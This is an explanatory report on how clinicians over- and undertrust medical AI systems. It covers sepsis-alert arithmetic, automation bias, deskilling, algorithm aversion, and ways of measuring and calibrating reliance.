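Doctors would have noticed many of the false alarms, but the missed cases were much harder to notice. Suppose 66 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, a rate that fits the program's reported performance.

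| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |

When the program gives no alert, it is right for 775 of 819 patients, or about 95%. But 93.4% of all patients don't have sepsis, so a program that never gave an alert would be right almost as often. The doctor therefore learns almost nothing when there is no alert, but she could go for weeks without seeing the program miss a case. She might well distrust the program's alerts yet trust it too much when it gives none.

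People can also fail to learn from errors even when they see the evidence, partly because their own decisions distort it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

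The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
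| 1: effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices in the first experiment made the labels look accurate. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the high-sensitivity group and 17 of the 30 in the other. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. Anyone who counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and do the same for untreated patients. The typical physician left only about three patients in the high-sensitivity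 group untreated, which is too few to learn much from.

This explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The physicians gave the drug to more patients labeled high-sensitivity, so they saw about 16 of those patients recover after taking it, compared with about eight in the low-sensitivity group. Vinas and colleagues think that seeing many treated patients recover creates an illusion that the treatment works. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more low-sensitivity patients also rated it as more effective for those patients.

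A real doctor would know more about the disease and the patients than these physicians did, but she would rarely learn the outcome so quickly.

### Fluent and assured language

A language model writes fluent prose whether or not its answer is right. In people, fluency is some evidence of competence, because someone who knows little about kidney disease usually has trouble talking about it at length. If readers judge a chatbot the same way, they will trust its wrong answers too much. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites warnings that people, especially those still learning, may accept output too early because it is convenient and fluent.

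A diagnosis that an AI writes in prose is also hard to check. A radiologist can look at a region that an AI has marked and decide within seconds whether anything is there. But Sánchez suggests that checking an argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

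*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of how physicians respond to a chatbot's errors, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

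Physicians who received only the chatbot's original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received wrong ones in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, the second group's in 76.1%. Because only half of the second group's cases contained an error, the effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference. If the second group did as well as the first on its unaltered cases, its top diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the altered ones. Many physicians therefore resisted the bad advice or never looked at it. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

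Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, but it does show that 20 hours was not enough to prevent the errors. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial also had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much the good recommendations helped.

Both groups in the trial read similarly fluent text, so it measured the effect of errors rather than fluency, although NEJM Clinician presents it as a test of a "fluency trap". In an experiment reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students who could freely question ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations and became more confident in their answers. Ren suggests that fluency makes people more confident, but the experiment did not vary fluency either. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in assured and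 in hesitant language. The nearest evidence in Denecke and Gabarron's survey is that a chatbot's tone made little difference.

Physicians may be less easily led in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because if the chatbot's conclusions usually matched the physician's, relying on them would leave little trace in the notes, and an average result could hide a few harmful errors.

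### Updates

A system can change after its users have learned its limits through long experience. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) argues that the division of work between people and AI has to change as the AI gets better at a task, and that deciding who should do what is hardest in a "zone of uncertainty". But an update that improves a program overall can make it worse at something its users had learned to leave to it.

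Suppose a sepsis program is right about 90% of patients, both overall and among the 10% who take a certain heart drug. An update raises its overall accuracy to 94% but lowers its accuracy for patients on the drug to 70%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients on the drug | 10 | 30 |
| 900 other patients | 90 | 30 |
| All patients | 100 | 60 |

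The hospital correctly announces that the new version makes 40% fewer errors. The doctor had learned that she didn't need to take special care with patients on the drug, so she now trusts the program too much for those patients. If she sees one of them a week and always learns the outcome, she can expect three errors in the first ten weeks. The old version would have made three or more errors in ten such patients about 7% of the time, so she could reasonably attribute the three errors to bad luck.

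She would also be slow to change her mind if her trust became more stable with experience, as in Guo and Yang's model. Stable trust is sensible if the program stays the same, but after an update much of her experience is with the old version. A program can also become less accurate without an update if the patients change, for example when a new infection spreads.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

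A doctor has to be able to do at least part of a program's job to notice when it is wrong. If she does less of that work because the program does it, she may get worse at it. She would then have more reason to rely on the program, because she would be a weaker substitute for it, but she would also find its errors harder to catch.

The main evidence for this is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some procedures without it. When they worked without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

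Van Zyl overstates the result in calling it the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can make doctors worse without it, because the study was observational and compared two periods. If doctors began to reserve the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but as Sánchez points out, changes in the mix of patients, the season or other trends could still explain it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but looked less carefully because they were used to the AI searching for them, in which case they might recover quickly.

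### How often researchers report overreliance

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Ten of those 57 (about 18%) described overreliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations. This percentage doesn't measure how often clinicians rely too much on AI or how many of them do.

Most of the studies could not have measured how common the problem is. Strong and colleagues found that people rated their own trust or something similar in 41 of the 57 studies, researchers observed behaviour in 17, and only six compared trust with whether the AI was right (some used more than one method). Researchers can't detect overreliance by asking doctors how they feel about a program, or by testing a program that makes no mistakes. But researchers studying errors usually include far more of them than a clinic would see. The real rate of overreliance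 could be higher or lower than 18%, and it surely differs between a mammogram program and a chatbot.

### Does following wrong advice prove overtrust?

Someone who relies on a good system will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so following wrong advice does not by itself show too much trust. Suppose that a doctor working alone judges correctly whether a patient has sepsis 80% of the time, that a program does so 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, they will disagree about 230. The program will be right about 190 of these and the doctor about 40. If she always follows the program, she will be right about 950 patients instead of 800, but she will also give up a correct judgment 40 times. Someone who reviewed only those 40 cases would wrongly conclude that she trusted the program too much.

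This situation may become more common. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. In the trial of written cases, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored far below the 92% it scored alone, and they would have done better by following it more.

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment overtrusted the system, but they may also have had good reason to follow its suggestions. Someone who knows nothing about a system's accuracy and then sees it get ten out of ten right should expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, in the Beta model with *α* and *β* both starting at 1). If the rating were a simple yes or no and the radiologist were right 80% of the time, she should side with the system when they disagree, since it would be right in about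 73% of such cases. But the system was right in only 70% of the next 40 cases, and at that accuracy she should have trusted herself.

People can also follow advice they don't trust. A doctor may have no time to check it, or may fear the consequences of overruling it. Sánchez explains that the law is unsettled, and that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The problem isn't limited to machines. Physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study did about as badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from a human expert or a machine.

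Vinas and colleagues' first experiment tested this more directly by asking the physicians how reliable they thought the AI had been. If overtrust had made them follow its labels, those who thought it more reliable should have followed them more, but they did not. The researchers asked only one question about reliability, and only after the task, so they may have missed a real effect. They also accept that it could be sensible to defer to an AI about an unknown disease, just as physicians defer to established protocols.

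But deference explains only which patients the physicians treated. Nobody required them to rate the drug as more effective in patients the AI had labelled as highly sensitive, yet they did so after seeing the outcomes of 60 patients. These physicians had come to believe the label, whereas a doctor who follows one because of a protocol or a lack of time can still notice that it is wrong.

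## When trust falls short of what the system can do

A doctor can also trust a correct label or score too little. Suppose the sepsis program rightly gives a patient a high score, but she ignores it because the last two high scores were false alarms, and his treatment starts hours late. Afterwards she may remember a difficult diagnosis and forget that she dismissed a correct alert. Undertrust can come from repeated false alarms or from an error the doctor saw early on. It can also come from strong confidence in her own judgment, or from doubts about the motives of whoever built or bought the program.

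### Seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, on how people respond to an algorithm's errors. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the student had ranked among classmates. They also heard about a statistical model that used the same facts.

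One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, a second saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They later rated their confidence in their own forecasts and in the model's on a five-point scale.

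| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, and choosing their own forecasts $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

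Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when people chose between the model and another participant, and in two studies where people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors in the ranking studies were almost twice as large as the model's. Among those who had seen the model do better, the effect was significant in the larger ranking study, which had 1,036 people, but not in the smaller one.

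The effect was not always large. In the larger airline study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to give a perfect answer. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts chose the model, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in that study had reason to lower their opinion of the model. Those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was about six. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 16, which was still too high, but they trusted the model too little on average error, which they put at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4. They estimated their own average error correctly, at 8.3 ranks.

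On average, participants still expected the model to do better than they would, both in perfect answers and in average error. The results therefore can't be explained by a belief that people are more likely to be exactly right, although that belief might explain why people reject algorithms in unpredictable domains. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's. Their participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which might make human errors easier to forgive.

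### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. (He weighed 164.) Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards it:

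weight on advice = (final guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then says 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was also the average weight among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive one person would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

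The main difference between the two sets of experiments is that Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's forecasts also preferred the model or were indifferent.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past forecasts, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. In most of their other experiments, people compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, so confidence in their own judgment was less likely to count against the algorithm.

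People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still undertrust it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one earlier participant or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the one person's guess a weight of about 0.5, equal to their own, and the average of 314 guesses a weight of almost 1. They actually gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favored the algorithm but underweighted its advice by much more.

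Two recent meta-analyses support the view that preferences depend on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 results on consumers, found that people preferred humans by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating an AI will give a lower rating than a random person rating a human about 56% of the time.

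People's concern with capability may also explain part of the resistance to medical AI that Longoni and colleagues reported. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed Longoni and colleagues' data and found that people preferred the human when both had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

Perceived capability can't be the whole explanation, though, because many of Dietvorst's participants chose their own judgment over a model they thought was better. An average preference for humans is evidence of undertrust only where the AI performs at least as well as the humans.

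### Self-confidence and doubts about purpose

People may turn a system down because they are confident in their own judgment, even if they trust the system as much as others do. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is easier than getting within five. They chose the model less often than the other participants did. Their confidence in the model was about the same (2.84, compared with 2.73), but they had more confidence in themselves (3.20, compared with 2.67). A hospital that showed such people evidence of a program's accuracy would be addressing their trust in the program rather than their confidence in themselves, which is the reason they turn it down.

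Professional experience can also reduce reliance on advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so they did not have a particular dislike of algorithms. When they thought the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

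Doubt about a system's purpose is harder to remove with evidence of good performance than doubt about its ability. Imagine that a program predicts which patients can safely go home, and that the doctor suspects the hospital bought it to free beds. If a patient goes home and stays well, that is consistent with both her suspicion and the official explanation. To change her mind, the hospital would have to show her who chose the threshold for discharge and what they were trying to achieve. She might also be right, just as someone would have been right to question the algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs.

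### False alarms and silence

People can lose trust in alarms in two ways. In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is staying inactive while it is silent. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the usual one. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that an alarm often means nothing, while misses mainly reduce reliance by showing that silence is not safe. After repeated false alarms, a doctor might be slow to respond to a program's alarms but still assume that patients without one are well.

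In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, ten (1%) have sepsis. A program detects 90% of the septic patients and raises no alarm for 90% of the others.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms (about 8%) are true, although the program classifies 90% of patients correctly. Suppose that early treatment spares a septic patient 100 units of harm, and that treatment does 10 units of harm to a patient without sepsis. Treating everyone with an alarm would then prevent 900 units of harm and cause 990. A doctor is therefore right to require more evidence than an alarm before treating a patient.

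She could instead examine each patient briefly. If this identifies 80% of the septic patients and nobody else, it prevents 720 units of harm. If the time for each examination is worth 5 units, the time for all 108 is worth 540, so the examinations are worthwhile. On a busy night the same time might be worth 8 units per examination, or 864 in total, which is more than the harm prevented. She would then do better to ignore most of the alarms and examine only the patients who worry her for some other reason.

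Ignoring alarms because they take too much effort to follow up is different from thinking they mean nothing. After an alarm from this program, sepsis is about eight times as likely as it was before. But there is a 42% chance that the first ten alarms a doctor sees will all be false ((99/108)¹⁰ ≈ 0.42). If she concludes that the program doesn't work, she undertrusts it, and if she stops looking at the alarms, she may never see the evidence that would change her mind.

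The two kinds of error also respond to different improvements.

| Septic patients detected | Others left without an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 8.3% | 99.89% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 99% | 47.6% | 99.90% |

Cutting the system's false alarms to a tenth would give the doctor a strong new reason to act on an alarm, whereas cutting the number of patients it misses would give her almost none. In the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, frequent false alarms or a poor fit with clinicians' routines also made AI output more work to review and disrupted other tasks.

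### Radiologists who underused accurate predictions

The strongest evidence that medical experts can underuse good advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that first appeared in 2023. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed real past patients from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, in all four combinations. For every patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

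Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier answers. The remaining 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues study how a radiologist changed her mind about a particular patient.

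The study used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the participants' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but on average their diagnoses did not significantly improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought them 4% closer to the standard.

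The average combines opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines her own opinion with the AI's:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds)

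The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI makes such a prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and the model that best fits their data includes it.

The second mistake in the same model is that participants updated their estimates as if the AI's opinion were independent of their own. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so part of what the AI contributes is something she has already seen.

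Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a prediction that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Among patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, it is only twice as common in those with pneumonia. The correct odds are then 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, she multiplies her odds by six and arrives at 60%. If she also gives it half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1), she multiplies them by √6 and arrives at 38%, which is close to correct because the two mistakes nearly cancel. But if the AI had detected something she had missed, so that its prediction was six times as common even among patients with similar X-rays, 60% would be correct and she would still arrive at 38%.

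Undertrust explains only part of the result. Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI's predictions too little weight, the predictions would still improve their decisions, though by less than they could. The predictions can make decisions worse because radiologists also treat them as independent of their own information. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but not the second. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists learn to avoid both, either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone.

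In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they had a low opinion of it either. They may have respected it but not known how much a particular prediction should change their judgment, since few people can work out the odds above in their heads.

The experiment used past cases, so no patient's care depended on the answers, but the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients. The AI came from research published in 2019. A newer one might have a larger lead over radiologists, and underweighting its predictions would then sacrifice more accuracy. Yu and colleagues later found that a radiologist's characteristics did not predict whether the AI would help, but they used the same data, so their analysis isn't an independent replication.

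### Justified refusal

A radiologist is sometimes right to overrule an accurate AI because she has information it lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The radiologist can learn this from the patient's history, which an AI given only the image doesn't have.

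The same is true of a group of patients for whom a program works badly. Suppose the sepsis program is right for 95% of 1,000 patients overall but only 70% of the 100 who have had an organ transplant, because the drugs they take can hide a fever. The doctor alone is right for 85% of patients in either group. If she and the program err independently, they will disagree as follows.

| Patients | Disagreements | Program right | Doctor right |
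|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a transplant | 36 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 900 others | 149 | 132 | 17 |

If she always overrules the program when they disagree, she will be right in 71% of the disagreements about transplant patients but only 11% of those about other patients. Overruling it is justified for transplant patients, but for the others it would be undertrust or too much confidence in herself. To tell these cases apart, a hospital would need to record her reasons and the patients' outcomes separately for each group, as well as how often she overruled the program.

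Often nobody has those figures. If a hospital installs a program that no one has tested on its own patients, its doctors don't know whether it works there. Accuracy elsewhere is some evidence, but the patients, the laboratory equipment and the way staff record measurements may differ. Doctors whose hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis program before its independent test were in this position. Most of the program's alerts turned out to be false, so a doctor who refused to treat patients on the alerts alone had good reason to, though the refusal might have looked stubborn.

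A lack of local testing doesn't justify refusing a program indefinitely. A doctor without local evidence can say what results would persuade her, such as a certain share of true alerts among the hospital's last 200, and change her mind if she gets them. If the results are good and she still refuses, the lack of testing was probably not her real reason.

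## How miscalibrated trust is measured and corrected

To find out whether such a doctor trusts the hospital's sepsis program too little, the hospital has to compare her trust in it with how well it works on her patients. Researchers often measure trust without making this comparison. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. None was a field study, and only two were about medicine. The survey excluded various other medical papers because the researchers had aimed to increase trust regardless of how good the system was.

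### Asking people how much they trust a system

The most common questionnaire in the survey, used in 16 of the 96 studies, is Jian, Bisantz and Drury's (2000). *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 12 items covering a system's reliability and integrity as well as overall trust. The Trust in AI Scale, a newer questionnaire, has 30 items in six groups, including ability, integrity and transparency. Another newer one, the Trust Of Automated Systems Test, separately measures how well people think a system performs and how well they think they understand it.

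These distinctions matter because an event can change one part of trust without changing another. A survey by Wischnewski and colleagues describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert on how a robot can repair trust after a mistake. Strategies such as apologies and promises made the robot seem more benevolent and honest, but generally no more able. Averaging all the answers might have led the researchers to conclude that people trusted the robot's work more. Few researchers in the survey analysed the parts of trust separately.

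Cheung and colleagues say that people may give biased answers to questionnaires or not recognise how much they trust something. Questionnaires also interrupt people, so researchers can't use them continuously. Some researchers therefore ask a single quick question, which is less disruptive but less reliable.

Even careful answers to a trust questionnaire are hard to compare with a system's performance. If a doctor's average score is 5 out of 7 and the program she uses is correct for 85% of her patients, we can't tell whether 5 is too high. Asking her to estimate the program's accuracy would put both numbers on the same scale, but her trust may differ from her belief about its accuracy.

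### Agreement rates and signals from the body

Some researchers measure trust by recording what people do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

Questionnaires and behaviour give related but different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which how much people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. This is well above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review, but it explains only about 18% of the variance in behaviour.

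Cheung and colleagues looked for physical signs of trust. They had 30 people listen to songs that each person had already classed as liked or disliked. Before each song, one of three recommendation systems predicted whether the listener would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, measured the listeners' pupil size, and asked for a trust rating after every ten songs.

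From the first ten songs, the listeners gave the more accurate systems higher trust ratings. The strength of a slow brain rhythm called theta also differed between the systems, but in another order. It was lowest for the 80% system, higher for the 20% system and highest for the 50% system, though the last two did not clearly differ. Theta is therefore not a simple measure of trust, because the least trusted system did not produce the highest or lowest reading.

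The 20% system also shows that a system can be useful even when people don't trust it. A system that is wrong 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, if its user reverses the answers. A model based on the listeners' song ratings suggested that they had learned to expect the opposite of the 20% system's predictions, though nobody had told them how accurate it was.

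### Comparing trust with capability

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of judging whether trust matches capability. The most common is to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Suppose one program is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but doctors believe the figures are 95% and 85%. The doctors would pass this test while overestimating the worse program by 25 percentage points.

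Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, which has a similar weakness. If four programs are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and doctors estimate their accuracy at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is too high. A correlation shows whether trust rises and falls with capability, which is closer to resolution than to calibration.

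In 18 of the surveyed papers, researchers compared people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. For example, Jensen and colleagues had participants look for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. Participants could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers could therefore calculate how many images a person should hand over. In one condition, leaving 18 images to the aid counted as overtrust and leaving ten counted as undertrust. But a participant may have handed over 18 images to avoid work, not because they trusted the aid too much.

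Any method of measuring miscalibrated trust has to compare a person's trust in a system with the system's accuracy on the same cases. A program that detects sepsis might be correct for 95% of a hospital's patients but only 80% of one doctor's, because many of hers take a drug that hides the usual signs. If she thinks it is correct for 80% of her patients, comparing her estimate with the hospital's overall figure would wrongly suggest that she trusts the program too little.

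### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed a way to make this comparison case by case. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = cases switched to the AI's answer/cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their answer/cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

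Suppose a doctor and a program both say whether each of 100 patients has sepsis.

| Who was right at first | Patients | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | Keeps her answer | 65 |
| Neither | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the program | 20 | Switches for 15 | 15 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | Keeps her answer for 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 84 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. If she keeps her other 70 answers, she is right about 84 patients. She would have been right about 75 on her own, and the program alone is right about 85. She relied on it too little for five patients and too much for six, so neither "overtrust" nor "undertrust" describes her well.

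An agreement rate doesn't show whether the doctor switched to the program's answer for the right patients. Her final answer matches the program's for 91 of the 100 patients, because the two agreed about 70 from the start and she switched for 21. Two colleagues could give the same initial answers and also switch for 21 patients, which would make their agreement rates 91% too. If one switched for all 20 patients for whom only the program was right, and for one of the ten for whom only the initial answer was right, he would be right about 94 patients. If the other switched for 11 of the 20 and all of the ten, he would be right about 76.

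A low share doesn't prove that the doctor made an avoidable mistake. If nothing she saw distinguished the ten patients for whom the program was wrong from the 20 for whom it was right, her best policy would be to follow it every time. She would then be right about 85 patients, and her relative self-reliance would be zero. In fact she could tell the two groups apart slightly, since she switched for 60% of the ten and 75% of the 20. If she had switched for 70% of both groups, she would have been right about only 82 patients.

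The method works only if someone knows the right answers, and it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may change how they respond to it. Researchers also disagree about what to call the results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying the same decisions. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under one classification and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. The paper finds little research on which classification is valid across fields.

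### Showing the system's uncertainty

A display of uncertainty can help people decide which results to check. Suppose the sepsis program is wrong about ten of 100 patients. It marks 20 results as uncertain, including six of the wrong ones. If the doctor checks those 20 and catches 80% of the errors among them, she will correct about five. If she checked 20 patients at random, she would correct fewer than two on average. The display helps only if the program marks wrong results as uncertain more often than correct ones. Otherwise, she would do no better than with random checks and might feel falsely reassured about the other 80 patients.

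Displaying uncertainty is harder with a chatbot, because one answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed the display should be. They gave eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer, to US adults who had a university degree and no medical job. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web before deciding. The analysis covered the 192 people who passed the screening and attention checks.

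One group was shown no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
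| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading of uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. By the measures used in the 100-patient example, this would tend to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

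The scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers and less likely to check. Participants in this group opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But replacing outside evidence with the model's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't measurably improve their accuracy.

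The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good estimates, since current models are often confident when they are wrong. Better estimates might have helped more.

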